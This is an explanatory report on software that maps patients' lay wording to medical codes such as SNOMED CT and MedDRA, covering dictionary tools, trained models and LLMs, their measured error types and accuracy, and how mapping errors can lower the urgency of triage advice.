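# Clinician Oversight and Validation of Tools That Map Patients' Words to Medical Concepts

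## How software maps a patient's words to medical concepts

Medical concept mapping connects words in ordinary text to entries in a standard medical vocabulary. For example, a patient writes "head spinning a little", and software records "dizziness", usually with a code number. Computer scientists also call this task concept normalization or entity linking. The standard vocabulary, called a *terminology*, is a controlled list of medical concepts and the relations between them. Each *medical concept* has its own code and stands for one meaning, however a writer words it. A *mention* is the stretch of text that refers to a symptom, illness, drug or other medical matter. A *mapping* is the link from a mention to a concept, and a *mapping tool* is software that makes such links, alone or as part of a larger system.

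Several kinds of health software can depend on mapping patients' words to medical concepts. Symptom checkers use a person's description of a complaint to suggest how soon and where to seek care. Doctors' practices receive requests through online forms, and patients write to their care teams through hospital and clinic portals. Drug companies and regulators collect reports of side effects. Much of the software behind these services sorts, counts and applies rules, which requires codes. For example, a rule that moves chest symptoms to the front of a practice's queue can act on "like a belt round my ribs" only after the phrase has been turned into the code for a tight chest.

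Patients and clinicians often use different words for the same thing. *Consumers' Use of UMLS Concepts on Social Media* (Park, He and colleagues, 2016) reviews earlier evidence of this gap. Health questions from the public contain more misspelled medical terms and more background story than professionals' questions do. When researchers reworded the public's health searches in professional terms, about 40% of them gave better results. Other early researchers ran mapping software on patients' emails, including messages to a cancer information service in Pittsburgh, to see which concepts people wrote about.

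### The terminologies

The US National Library of Medicine maintains the Unified Medical Language System (UMLS). The system combines nearly 190 vocabularies and gives expressions with the same meaning a single identifier (Azam, Jiang and Bernard, 2026, *Normalizing Health Concepts with Biomedical Embedding and LLMs*). One of these vocabularies, SNOMED CT, has roughly 350,000 concepts, from symptoms and diseases to body parts and procedures, and is widely used in health record systems.

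MedDRA, the Medical Dictionary for Regulatory Activities, is used in drug safety. *CTG-DB* (2026), a database of side effects from clinical trials, adopts it as the common terminology because it is the main one used in regulatory work on side effects. Its Lowest Level Terms include lay expressions, and each belongs to a broader Preferred Term. According to *SIDEKICK* (2026), a resource on drug effects, MedDRA groups terms by how people expect to look them up, so terms grouped together may not be biologically related. The Human Phenotype Ontology lists the observable abnormalities that go with disease. Its usual test sets come from genetics clinic notes and research abstracts, and the ontology matters less for patients' own messages.

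A consumer health vocabulary lists lay expressions beside the professional terms for the same thing. The main open one in English is part of the UMLS, so its lay terms link directly to SNOMED CT concepts. Building such a list takes human labor. Commonly, an algorithm proposes pairs and people review them, as Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2019) describe in *Development of a Consumer Health Vocabulary by Mining Health Forum Texts*. Their own system's results show why the review is needed. Its top ten suggestions for the Chinese word for diarrhea included two true synonyms (a colloquial phrase for loose bowels and a typing error), but most of the others were different complaints, such as vomiting and abdominal pain.

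Lists also become outdated. Azam and colleagues point out that the open English vocabulary has not been updated since 2011. *Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation* (2026) combined it with newer plain-language resources to produce 71,386 pairs of lay and clinical terms, but even a list that large covers only the phrases someone has added.

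Patients pick up professional terms, and the gap between their language and medical terminology can look small. Park and colleagues found that SNOMED CT contained between 84.9% and 95.9% of the concepts that their software identified in diabetes blogs, questions and answers. These figures probably overstate SNOMED CT's coverage of patients' language, because they exclude lay phrases that the software failed to recognize.

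### One message, four mappings

Suppose a patient types this into a practice's online form: "Tight feeling across my chest since last night, probably just heartburn. No sweating. My dad had a heart attack at 50." The message mentions four symptoms or conditions. The software needs to map each one to a concept and give it a *context label*, which records whether it is present or denied, current or past, and the patient's own or someone else's.

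| Mention | Concept in SNOMED CT | Context label |
|---|---|---|
| "Tight feeling across my chest" | Tight chest (23924001) | Present, current, the patient's own |
| "heartburn" | Heartburn | Possible (the patient's guess), current, the patient's own |
| "sweating" | Sweating (415690000) | Denied, current, the patient's own |
| "heart attack" | Myocardial infarction | Occurred, past, the patient's father |

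Find-A-Code's *Tight chest 23924001* lists the first code as active and classifies it as both a finding of the chest region and a sensation of tightness. OpenCodelists' *Symptoms*, a clinician-reviewed code list for chest tightness, also includes it, alongside two other codes with almost the same name. The code for sweating appears in *COMETA* (Basaldella, Liu and colleagues, 2020), which used the July 2019 release of SNOMED CT.

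"Since last night" and "at 50" are treated here as time details of the tightness and the father's heart attack, not as separate concepts. The heartburn is harder to label because the patient offers it only as a possible explanation. A scheme with only "present" and "denied" can't represent a guess well, so the table adds "possible". The father's heart attack can defensibly be coded in two ways, because SNOMED CT also contains concepts that include the family history. Whoever sets the standard for a tool has to choose one form and use it consistently.

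### From text to code

A mapping tool first has to find mentions of medical concepts in the text. cTAKES, a program designed for health records, splits the text into sentences and the sentences into words. It then generates variant forms of each word, tags the parts of speech and passes the resulting phrases on for look-up. A *large language model* (LLM), which is trained on very large amounts of text and can read and write ordinary language, can find these mentions when given a written instruction.

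Xue, Somani and colleagues (2026), in *AskGLP1*, used an LLM this way on Reddit posts and WebMD reviews about weight-loss and diabetes drugs. They numbered the sentences of each post and had the LLM return the number of the sentence that supported each side effect. Ordinary code then checked that the extracted wording appeared in that sentence. In the chest message, the mention has to run from "tight" to "chest", because "chest" alone names only a body part.

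Comparing a mention closely with hundreds of thousands of concepts would take too long, so the tool next draws up a short list of candidates. Most recent tools do this with embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a phrase, and a model learns to give phrases of similar meaning similar lists. Azam and colleagues computed one embedding of 768 numbers for each of 3.59 million English terms in the UMLS. The tool computes an embedding for the mention too, and measures closeness by the cosine of the angle between the two:

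cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

A value near 1 means that the phrases' embeddings point in nearly the same direction. Some tools also use older search methods. For example, UMCR (Lamarche and Zouag, 2026), which was designed to work with any terminology, combines the nearest embeddings with exact matches and keyword search results, then keeps ten candidates.

The mention itself may be a poor search term. PILOT, which Tao and Liu (2026), in *Neighborhood-Aware Dual Biomedical Entity Linking*, present, has an LLM write two more phrases for each mention: a standard medical name and a broader category. For the chest message these might be "chest tightness" and "chest symptom". The search then uses a weighted mix of the three embeddings,

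q = w₁ · (mention) + w₂ · (standard name) + w₃ · (broader category),

where the weights add up to 1. Tao and Liu set them separately for each dataset.

Ranking the short list comes next. Similar wording is good evidence, but the rest of the sentence can change the answer. In an example from Basaldella and colleagues, a Reddit user writes about eyes and says that there is no "cloudiness". The literal concept is "Cloudy"; the right one in that sentence is "Hazy vision". PILOT therefore scores each of its 50 candidates twice, once for likeness of wording and once with a model that processes the mention in its sentence together with the candidate's synonyms and neighbors. It puts both scores on a common scale and adds them:

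final score = (1 − α) · (wording score) + α · (context score)

The number α, between 0 and 1, comes from tuning on a held-back part of the data. On COMETA, Basaldella and colleagues' dataset of Reddit mentions, removing the context score lowers accuracy by 5.3 percentage points, and removing the wording score lowers it by 2.8.

UMCR lets its LLM explore the terminology by looking up a concept's parents, children and siblings. The LLM can take at most eight actions before it must choose a concept or reject them all. In tests on four sets of clinical and research text, UMCR outperformed a fixed routine of retrieving candidates and choosing one, but it is slow, taking about five seconds for each call to the LLM.

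A tool needs a way to return no concept. Xue and colleagues let their LLM choose one of ten candidates or none, and "food noise", a popular phrase for intrusive thoughts about eating, stayed uncoded in the patients' own words. The method of Azam and colleagues always returns the nearest concept, however distant, and they say this still needs work. COMETA leaves out mentions that have no SNOMED CT concept, so a high score on it doesn't show whether a tool can return no concept when none fits. *Abstention* means that a tool declines to code a mention and passes it to a person, so leaving a phrase uncoded in a database, where nobody may look at it, does not count.

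The context label is separate from the choice of concept. "Sweating" and "no sweating" map to the same concept with different labels. Software can confuse the two. In *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies*, Born, Kambhatla and colleagues (2026) used an LLM to filter out wrong mappings from hospital discharge summaries. The LLM sometimes rejected correct mappings because the text denied the symptom, as in "no vomiting".

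Whether software should keep symptoms that a patient denies, or events that happened to someone else, depends on what the software is for. Xue and colleagues wanted side effects that people had actually experienced, so they excluded symptoms that a writer feared, denied or only imagined, and counted only the writer's own drug use. A practice that triages messages (decides how urgently each patient needs care, and where) would want to keep details such as a patient's report of no sweating or a father's heart attack, correctly labeled.

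### Dictionaries, trained models and LLMs

The early tools, such as cTAKES and the National Library of Medicine's MetaMap, work like dictionaries. They compare the text with the names and synonyms in a terminology, allowing for some spelling variants and abbreviations. They are fast, and anyone can trace what they did. They do well on the text they were made for, and cTAKES scored 95.7% on health records in a 2010 test. On lay language in COMETA, it reached about 51%, which Basaldella and colleagues matched with a simple look-up table of phrases from their training data. MetaMap Lite, a later version of MetaMap, did far worse on tweets in the 2026 test by Azam and colleagues, with 11.8% correct. One recurring error was matching only part of a phrase, such as mapping "ache in joint" to "ache" instead of joint pain.

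Next came trained neural models, which learn from examples which expressions mean the same thing. SapBERT (2021) learned from millions of synonym pairs in the UMLS and still supplies the embeddings in PILOT and several other tools. Training helps most when the examples resemble the new text. In the 2020 COMETA paper, the best combination of dictionary, string matching and neural model got 79% right when every concept in the test had also appeared in training, and 57% when none had. By 2025, the strongest trained models had passed 82% on COMETA.

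LLMs handle slang and metaphor well but code numbers badly. An LLM that writes a code from memory generates it piece by piece, like any other text, so the code may look right but match no concept. When Born and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 to supply SNOMED CT codes from memory for clinicians' discharge summaries, between 11% and 19% of the codes did not exist in the current US release.

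Most of the malformed codes failed the check digit, a final digit that software can verify, so they are easy to catch. A real code for the wrong concept is harder to catch. Ahn, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *An Agentic Model Context Protocol Framework for Medical Concept Standardization*, gave an LLM 48 drug names. Without access to a terminology, it got none right. About a tenth of its codes did not exist, and the rest belonged to different names. With live look-up, it returned a valid code for all 48. Neither experiment used patients' writing, but the problem is that LLMs recall codes poorly, and there is no obvious reason why lay wording would fix that.

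Designers have mostly responded by having the LLM interpret the words and ordinary software find the code. Azam and colleagues had LLMs turn tweets into standard terms, such as "fought for breath" into "dyspnea", and then searched the UMLS for those terms. Columbia University's *Beyond the Guesswork* (2026) describes a similar tool for clinical and scientific text. Its LLM first spells out an unclear mention, such as "RA", which can mean rheumatoid arthritis, right atrium or renal artery. The tool then checks that the longer form keeps the original meaning and uses pattern matching to assign the concept.

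Look-up does not guarantee good mappings. When Born and colleagues gave their LLMs candidates from SNOMED CT, the models almost stopped inventing codes, but they found only about a quarter of the reference mappings, and most of what they returned was wrong. I would not generalize this result to all look-up, because the search offered only five candidates per mention, compared mentions only with formal concept names, and used a general-purpose embedding model. The researchers also work for a company that sells a competing mapping engine, and they used that engine to help build the reference answers, a bias they acknowledge.

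### Accuracy in 2026

The best published results on patient-written text vary widely by task. In the table, top-1 accuracy is the share of mentions for which the tool's first choice is the reference concept. F1 is a score from 0 to 1 that falls when a tool misses mappings or adds wrong ones.

| Text and terminology | Starting point | Tool | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMETA: Reddit posts, SNOMED CT | Mention already marked | PILOT, trained on this dataset (Tao and Liu) | 88.0% top-1 accuracy |
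| AskAPatient: drug-review phrases, SNOMED CT | Mention already marked | PILOT, trained on this dataset (Tao and Liu) | 91.7% top-1 accuracy |
| 102 phrases from tweets, UMLS | Phrase already marked | GPT-4o mini with look-up (Azam and colleagues) | 98.0% accuracy |
| Reddit and WebMD side effects, MedDRA | Side effect already extracted | GPT-6 Luna with look-up (Xue and colleagues) | 96 of 100 agreed with annotators |
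| CADEC: patient forum posts, SNOMED CT and MedDRA | Raw text | CONORM, a 2023 trained model (Lamarche and Zouag) | F1 0.65 |
| CADEC, as above | Raw text | UMCR, no training (Lamarche and Zouag) | F1 0.27 |
| COMETA, as above | Raw text | UMCR, no training (Lamarche and Zouag) | F1 0.34 |

The highest figure comes from the narrowest test, in which all 102 tweet phrases describe either fever or difficulty breathing, so the tool had only two correct concepts to find. The 96 out of 100 also needs careful interpretation, because the annotators chose from the same ten candidates as the LLM, and the comparison could not detect cases where the right concept was missing from the list. For people's reasons for taking the drugs, Xue and colleagues did count missing concepts as errors, and accuracy was 81%, compared with 89% agreement without that correction. Their extraction step had already missed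 about a fifth of the side effects in Reddit posts.

PILOT has the strongest results on a broad range of lay language. LLMs working from memory score far lower, with GPT-4 getting 40.3% on COMETA when asked directly. But PILOT was trained on examples from each dataset. When no concept fits a mention exactly, annotators choose a near one, and their habits in doing so differ between datasets. Tao and Liu say that training lets the tool learn those habits, and that their figures do not show how it would perform without such examples or in real clinical settings. A practice whose coders have other habits should expect different accuracy. Even at 88% accuracy per mention, a tool would get all four concepts in the chest message right only about 60% of the time, if its errors were independent. Mistakes in the context labels would lower that figure further.

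The raw-text scores better reflect how a tool would perform in use, since patients do not mark their own mentions. CADEC is a fair test of this. *Supervised Fine-Tuning or In-Context Learning?* (2025) describes it as 1,250 posts from a drug-review forum, in which annotators first marked the mentions and then assigned the concepts. CONORM's lead on CADEC shows how much training on similar text helps, but the same model scored 0.15 on drug labels. The COMETA figure probably understates UMCR's performance, because that dataset marks only selected terms and a tool may lose points for finding others. A supplier who quotes 90% accuracy and one who quotes an F1 of 0.6 may be describing tools of similar quality on different tasks.

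### Interpretation without a code

An LLM chatbot can answer the chest message without producing any of these mappings. Any link between "tight feeling across my chest" and the heart is made in the model's internal calculations, which leave no list of candidates, code or context label for a clinician to inspect. A reviewer sees only the patient's words and the advice, so if the advice is bad, the reviewer may be unable to tell whether the model treated the heartburn as fact, missed the father's heart attack, or interpreted the message correctly but got the urgency wrong.

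If a chatbot is asked afterwards to list its codes, the list is new text that may not match whatever produced the advice. Tests by Born and colleagues and by Ahn and colleagues also found that codes written from memory are unreliable. A designer who wants mappings open to inspection has to build in a mapping step whose output the rest of the system uses. Xue and colleagues did this by storing each side effect with its MedDRA term, the patient's wording and the source sentence. Without a mapping step to check against clinicians' coding, anyone approving a chatbot can test only its replies, though the absence of codes does not make its advice worse.

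## The ways a mapping goes wrong

A mapping tool can miss a mention, cut it in the wrong place, choose the wrong concept, attach the wrong context label or write the wrong code. The table sorts these errors by what a reviewer would see when comparing the patient's message with the tool's output. Some of the example phrases come from published error studies, and others are made up.

| Error | Patient's phrase | Wrong output | How a reviewer would notice |
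|---|---|---|---|
| Mention missed | "hooooooot flash" | Nothing | Only by reading the message itself, because the output holds no trace of the error |
| Mention split | "chemo brain" | Chemotherapy; brain | Neighboring words have separate codes, and neither code is a complaint |
| Wrong sense | "mod" (a vaping device) | Type 2 diabetes | The concept has nothing to do with the rest of the message |
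| Too broad or too narrow | "fibro flare" | Fibromyalgia | A word such as "flare" has no counterpart in the concept's name, or the name adds detail the patient never gave |
| Wrong context label | "No sweating" | Sweating, present | Nearby words such as "no", "last year" or "my dad" contradict the label |
| Severity or duration lost | "awful headache for three weeks" | Headache | Nothing in the record corresponds to "awful" or "three weeks" |
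| Wrong code | "the runs" | "Diarrhea", with a code that does not exist or belongs to another concept | The code, looked up in the current release, has a different official name or none |

### Twelve causes in a cancer community

The first studies of mapping errors in patients' writing tested dictionary tools. Brennan and Aronson (2003) ran MetaMap on patients' emails and found phrases split too finely ("feeling nauseous" in two pieces), nonsensical mappings (the verb "back" as a part of the body) and errors on words with several meanings. Smith and Wicks (2008) found that over half of the symptoms that members of the website PatientsLikeMe had typed in did not map to the UMLS, often because of slang or misspelling. Keselman and colleagues (2008) found fewer unmapped terms in community posts.

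In *Automatically Detecting Failures in Natural Language Processing Tools for Online Community Text*, Park, Hartzler and colleagues (2015) ran MetaMap on 9,657 posts from CancerConnect, an online community for people with cancer and their families, and kept only its top-ranked concept for each term. The five researchers read samples of the output in repeated rounds, agreed on which mappings were wrong, and sorted the errors into three types with twelve causes. They then built an automatic detector for each cause. Together the detectors flagged 188,411 failures, equal to 49% of MetaMap's 383,572 mappings.

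Word ambiguity made up 82% of the flagged failures, wrong boundaries 16% and missed terms 2%. In the breakdown below, precision is the share of a detector's flags that were correct in a sample the researchers checked by hand. The percentages of errors in the breakdown add up to more than 100% because some errors have two causes.

| Type | Cause | Example | Share of failures | Detector's precision |
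|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary | Phrase split | "chemo brain" as chemotherapy and brain | 15.9% | 82% |
| Missed term | Misspelling | "byopsi" | 1.3% | 80% |
| Missed term | Community abbreviation | "PC" for prostate cancer | 0.6% | 88% |
| Ambiguity | The pronoun "I" | Iodides | 32.4% | 100% |
| Ambiguity | Verbs | "said" as an immune disease of monkeys | 27.2% | 32% |
| Ambiguity | Inconsistent mapping | "stage" as six different concepts | 15.6% | 66% |
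| Ambiguity | Names | "Meg" as the drug megestrol | 5.3% | 66% |
| Ambiguity | Colloquial words | "hi" as Hawaii or a gene | 2.2% | 100% |
| Ambiguity | Internet slang | "LOL" as a gene | 1.8% | 100% |
| Ambiguity | Email and web addresses | "net" as a gene | 0.8% | 100% |
| Ambiguity | Abbreviations and contractions | "I'd" as incision and drainage | 0.2% | 82% |
| Ambiguity | Numbers | "12pm" as a dental prosthesis | 0.1% | 100% |

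The detectors needed no hand-coded answers. To find split phrases, the researchers ran a second, general-purpose parser and flagged neighboring mappings that this parser placed in one phrase. This caught "chemo brain", for which the UMLS already had a concept. To find missed terms, they corrected the spelling or wrote out the abbreviation, ran MetaMap again and counted the extra mappings. They caught most of the ambiguous words with lists of first names and chat slang, patterns for times and web addresses, and software that tags parts of speech. To find inconsistent mappings, they assumed that a word's most frequent concept was the right one. That assumption failed for "radiation", which MetaMap usually mapped to research on radiotherapy when members meant the treatment.

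To test the detectors, the researchers checked 600 flagged cases, 50 for each cause, and 600 mappings that no detector had flagged. Overall precision was 83%, and the detectors had flagged 93% of the real errors in the sample (recall). Because each cause supplied 50 cases, the precision figure gives rare causes the same weight as common ones. Weighting each detector by how often it fired lowers precision to about 72%, mainly because two-thirds of the verb flags were false alarms. With that weighting, and after allowing for errors the detectors missed, the share of wrong mappings was probably nearer 40% than 49%. Ambiguity would still account for about four-fifths of the failures.

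A tool that looks only for symptoms and illnesses would make a different mix of errors. It could discard iodides, genes and dental prostheses by category, which would remove the largest single cause, but some wrong senses would survive the filter. *Health Effects Associated With Electronic Cigarette Use* kept only symptoms and disorders from vaping forums, and its modified MetaMap still mapped "mod" to type 2 diabetes and "ect" to a form of epilepsy, though both words referred to devices. The researchers found these errors by sorting the concepts by frequency and reading the phrases mapped to each one. This check takes little effort and works for any mapping tool.

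The 2% for missed terms is a minimum, because the abbreviation detector worked only if some member had once spelled the abbreviation out, and the spelling detector depended on Google's suggestions. Those suggestions turned the misspelled name of a cancer drug into "dinosaur". *An Entity-based Claim Extraction Pipeline for Real-world Biomedical Fact-checking* (Wührl, Grimminger and Klinger, 2023) reports a later test on tweets, in which ScispaCy, an off-the-shelf linking tool, found no concept for 31% of 719 medical mentions that people had already marked. In a sample of 25 mappings, 15 were right, six were wrong but related, such as the one for "fibro flare", and four were unrelated, including one from "COVID" to the Covi Anxiety Scale.

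### Misreadings that remain with LLMs

LLMs interpret a word within its sentence, so pronouns, first names and chat slang should seldom mislead them as they misled MetaMap. But LLMs still miss mentions of symptoms. *Development of a benchmarking dataset for symptom detection using large language models* tested nine LLMs on transcripts of clinical conversations. For the three most common symptoms, misses outnumbered false detections in every case but one, where a small model, Llama-3.1 8B, reported cough too often. The paper attributes this largely to a simple prompt that gave no guidance on borderline cases such as coughing up blood.

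Choosing a concept at the right level of detail is also hard. *Automatic genetic phenotype normalization from dysmorphology physical examinations* analyzes 105 errors made by the best system in a competition that used clinicians' notes. The system, which used an LLM, missed 36 findings, recorded 24 normal findings as abnormal, and assigned the wrong concept to 45 findings that it had located at least in part. The most common fault, with 21 cases, was choosing a broader concept than the clinicians had chosen. Another 18 errors arose where clinicians had described a finding without using its medical name. Patients often write that way, so errors of this kind may well be more common in their messages.

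A boundary error can make a concept too broad. In *Generative Models and Sentence Transformers for the Recognition and Normalization*, the note "HANDS FEET: L clinodactyly" refers to a curved finger on the left hand. Every model extracted only "clinodactyly", which covers toes as well as fingers. LLMs can also merge mentions that should stay separate. *A framework for structuring Thai medical documents* reports that models, especially Gemini, often combined the interval, length and heaviness of a patient's periods into one finding. Xue and colleagues guard against this by telling their LLM to split "dry and sore throat" into two symptoms, because their coding step gives each phrase only one code.

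LLMs sometimes supply a code where none fits. Xue and colleagues checked 100 codes for people's reasons for taking a drug and found 11 errors in choosing among the candidate concepts, all for phrases that annotators had left uncoded. In five cases the right concept was missing from the list, and in six the patient had named no specific medical concept, only something like health in general. A reviewer can catch such errors by reading the patient's words without the code and asking whether they support so specific a concept.

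Strict scoring can mark a clinically valid mapping as wrong. The Thai researchers found this happened with a common stroke scale, which SNOMED CT lists in two separate branches. Chest tightness could cause the same problem because it has near-duplicate codes.

### Right term, wrong code

An LLM can interpret a phrase correctly and still attach the wrong code. *MSeqDR PMD-VR* (Shen, Lott and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem in the building of a registry of about 11,000 published cases of mitochondrial disease. The LLMs expanded abbreviations and found the right term in the Human Phenotype Ontology (HPO), but did not always give its correct identifier. GPT-4o and several open models had limitations that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not show in the same test, such as a higher rate of invalid identifiers. The paper gives no error rates, but it does say that people review the mappings.

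Hier, Platt and Obafemi-Ajayi (2025), in *Predicting Failures of LLMs to Link Biomedical Ontology Terms to Identifiers*, tested whether models could supply a term's identifier, separately from whether they understood language. They gave GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B each term's exact official name and asked only for its identifier. On 18,988 terms from the Human Phenotype Ontology (HPO), GPT-4o got 8.8% right and Llama 9.3%. On 4,023 Gene Ontology terms for parts of cells, GPT-4o got 17.8% right and Llama 16.7%.

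The researchers then tried to predict which terms would fail, using nine features of each term in a logistic regression:

log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + … + b₉x₉

Here p is the probability that the LLM gives the right identifier, each x is a feature and each b is its weight. The best predictors were measures of how often people had used the term or its identifier, such as the number of times curators had used it to annotate a disease. The length of the term's name and the term's depth in the hierarchy mattered little. Curators had never used about 40% of HPO terms to annotate a disease, and only 0.3% of the LLM's answers for those terms were right.

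For HPO, the regression separated successes from failures well, with an area under the curve of 0.94 for Llama and 0.95 for GPT-4o (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). Its accuracy was 93% to 95%, only slightly above the 91% or so that would come from predicting failure every time. It correctly predicted success for fewer than half of the terms that the LLMs got right.

More training may not solve the problem. In *From Memorization to Generalization* (2025), a model fine-tuned to produce gene symbols, which often resemble the gene's name, could handle name-symbol pairs it had never seen. Models fine-tuned to produce HPO and Gene Ontology identifiers, which are arbitrary numbers, could not handle unseen pairs. SNOMED CT codes are also numbers unrelated to the concept's name, so a model would probably have to memorize them one by one.

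The newer models that Born and colleagues tested on discharge summaries did better but still made many errors. With the mentions already marked, GPT-5.2 gave the right SNOMED CT code 30% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.5 39% and Claude Opus 4.6 45%. Counting each code once, 19% to 55% of the codes given in the tests without look-up did not exist. The share was lower counting repeats, at 11% to 19%, because most invented codes appeared only a few times each while real ones recurred.

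Some wrong codes pass a check-digit test. Between 3% and 5% of the codes were real but retired, which only a comparison with the current release would reveal. Others came from national or company extensions, such as those of Britain's National Health Service and the American health company Kaiser Permanente. GPT-5.2 sometimes switched to LOINC, a terminology for laboratory tests. For "MCV", a measure of red blood cell size, it once gave the correct LOINC code and at other times gave the code for tumor size.

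Born and colleagues found almost no correlation (−0.04) between how common a concept was in hospital notes and how often the models invented a code for it. This seems to conflict with Hier and colleagues' result, but they mainly counted published uses of a term and its identifier, and checked whether the answer was right rather than whether the code was invented. A symptom can be common on hospital wards while its code rarely appears in print, so a model may still give an everyday complaint the wrong code.

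How often LLMs invent codes also depends on the task. *Employing General-Purpose and Biomedical Large Language Models with Advanced Prompt Engineering* (2026) classifies 364 errors in code lists for drug-safety studies. Of these errors, 74% were omitted codes and 17% were codes from the wrong coding system. Only five were malformed or nonexistent codes. Many of the codes from the wrong system were real SNOMED CT codes, but the study used a different coding system.

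### Context, severity and duration

Context labels add more errors. *Design and implementation of a natural language processing system* describes MiADE, a tool that suggests SNOMED CT codes from clinicians' notes. On 50 discharge summaries, MiADE found symptoms and diagnoses with 79% precision and 85% recall. When the test also covered context labels, precision fell to 61% and recall to 74%.

A mapping can record a symptom as present when the patient denied it. *NSIDDx* (Singh, 2026) tested a diagnostic system with a small LLM on 750 published case reports and found 26 such reversals. "DENIED: hemoptysis" (coughing up blood) became hemoptysis, "DENIED: pain" became insensitivity to pain, and "No remarkable family history" became a hereditary disease. The system matched these phrases to concepts by similarity of meaning, which seems to handle denial poorly.

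The LLM also recorded denials that weren't in the text. In one case of sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease, it listed seven symptoms as absent, but the text described only one as absent. The system counts a denied symptom against any disease that usually causes it, and the false denials pushed the correct diagnosis to the bottom of its ranking. Patients leave a lot out of short messages, and not mentioning a fever isn't the same as denying one, so a reviewer should be able to point to the words behind every denial.

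Researchers have much less often measured whether a mapping loses severity and duration. Tests usually score only the concept, and a mild headache and an unbearable one can share the same concept. Xue and colleagues had annotators record the duration and intensity of each side effect, but did not score these details because the annotators recorded them inconsistently. Their rules accepted "severe" and "extreme" as ratings of intensity, but not "awful", "terrible" or "worst". Strict rules keep counts of side effects consistent, but annotators following these would record no intensity for "the worst headache of my life", so a practice that sorts messages by urgency would need different rules.

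### Errors in the chest message

A tool can map the earlier message badly and still leave a tidy record. The patient described a tight chest since last night, possible heartburn, no sweating and a father's heart attack at 50. Suppose the tool returns only "heartburn". Precision is perfect because the patient did mention heartburn, but the tool has missed three of the four mentions, so recall is 0.25 and F1 is 2 × 1 × 0.25 / (1 + 0.25) = 0.4. If the tool also labels heartburn "present", it turns the patient's guess into a reported symptom. A reviewer who sees only the code has no reason to doubt it, but one who sees the original message with the mapped words highlighted can see that "Tight feeling across my chest" is unmarked.

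The tool could also find all four concepts but assign the father's heart attack to the patient. The words "My dad" show that this is wrong, and the patient's age may too, since a 34-year-old can't have had a heart attack at 50. If the tool also records sweating as present, it has missed the "No" directly before it. A test that scores only concepts would still give this output four out of four.

Smaller losses are easier to overlook. The tool might map only "chest" and record a body part, or map the tightness correctly but drop "since last night". Any of these errors could change how urgently the practice responds. Checking that the codes exist would catch none of them, because every code in these outputs is valid.

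## How a wrong mapping misleads a person seeking care

A wrong mapping does harm when software or staff act on it. Many online health tools start from a main complaint. *SmartTriage* (2020) describes a symptom checker that Kaiser Permanente piloted in Southern California, in which a language model maps the patient's typed reason for a visit to one of 337 complaints. Meczner, Cohen and colleagues (2024) point out in *Controlling Inputter Variability in Vignette Studies Assessing Web-Based Symptom Checkers* that the first complaint can limit which conditions a checker considers and which symptoms it asks about.

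### The chest message on two branches

The patient described earlier wrote about a tight chest and guessed that it was heartburn. Suppose, for illustration, that the practice's tool uses its mappings to choose questions, set the request's place in a queue and apply rules for red-flag symptoms. These symptoms may signal an emergency or serious disease and need prompt assessment.

| Step | All four mentions mapped correctly | Mapped only to heartburn |
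|---|---|---|
| Follow-up questions | Does the tightness spread to your arm or jaw? Are you short of breath? | Does it come on after meals? Do antacids help? |
| Red-flag rule | Fires on current chest tightness | Finds no chest symptom to act on |
| Place in the queue | Top, for a clinician to assess at once | Routine, for a reply within days |
| Message to the patient | Get urgent help now | Try an antacid and wait |

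On the heartburn branch, every step after the mapping works as designed. The patient can truthfully answer the questions about meals and antacids, and nothing prompts them to mention the tightness again. The advice also matches their own guess, which makes it easy to believe.

The patient may well have heartburn. According to *Towards enhanced telephone triage for chest pain*, most people who go to hospital by ambulance with chest pain do not have a heart problem. But the causes range from heart attacks to stomach trouble, and a short message is not enough to tell them apart. The correct mapping gets the patient to someone who can identify the cause.

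Errors can also make a problem seem more urgent than it is. If a patient writes about a sore shoulder and mentions their father's heart attack, a tool that records the heart attack as the patient's own may send them to an emergency department unnecessarily.

Ilicki, Edman and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating digital triage symptom checker with historical triage-related adverse events*, show how input errors can change the advice a patient gets. They turned real mistakes in Swedish telephone triage into short written cases, and seven physicians entered these into a rule-based symptom checker. In 58 of 448 trials, the physician left out a symptom or added one. One physician reported sudden weakness in an arm when the case mentioned only pain and swelling, and the checker raised the urgency from "within a few hours" to "immediate". In all 58 trials, the urgency was right for the symptoms entered.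 The researchers left these trials out of their main result, so the checker's 91% accuracy measures how well its rules work when the input is correct.

The checker still set the urgency too low in 25 of the other 390 trials. In 11 of them, the patient needed immediate assessment, but the checker never asked the relevant questions because its medical content had gaps. The other 14 came from a rule designed to lower the urgency for some children with great thirst or frequent urination. None of these were mapping errors, but a mapping error that starts the checker on the wrong complaint could leave out the same questions. Some of the researchers work for Platform24, which makes the checker.

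### Errors that nobody sees

Patients can notice a wrong mapping only if the tool displays something that depends on it. They can object if a screen lists "heartburn" as the main problem, and odd follow-up questions may also alert them. But the patient in the chest example suggested heartburn, so neither the label nor questions about heartburn would seem strange.

Many errors never appear on the patient's screen, so patients usually cannot tell that a red-flag rule failed to fire, where they are in the queue, or that the tool has recorded their father's illness as their own. A clinician who sees only the codes or a summary will probably miss these errors too.

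When a practice sorts requests by software, errors that lower a request's urgency are both more dangerous and harder to find than errors that raise it. If the software wrongly maps a patient's words to heartburn, the clinician may not open the request for days. An error that raises the urgency brings the patient to a clinician sooner, and the clinician can correct it.

A chatbot's stated confidence may not help either. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) tested chatbots on 112 written psychiatric cases. In 23 answers to emergency cases, the chatbots advised less urgent care than the person needed, and they rated their confidence as high every time. About 96% of all ratings were high, so the ratings could hardly have separated good advice from bad. The test scored the chatbots' advice and did not examine mappings.

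### Tests of whole advice systems

Most published evidence records the final advice, and wrong advice may come from a mapping error, missing information, poor medical rules or bad judgment about urgency.

The most widely reported recent test examined ChatGPT Health, the consumer health chatbot that OpenAI launched in January 2026. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) describes the study, in which Ashwin Ramaswamy and colleagues wrote 60 cases across 21 specialties and three physicians set the right urgency for each. The researchers put every case to the chatbot under 16 conditions, varying the patient's race and gender, barriers to care, and whether someone played down the symptoms. ChatGPT Health under-triaged 52% of the emergencies, though it did well on strokes and severe allergic reactions.

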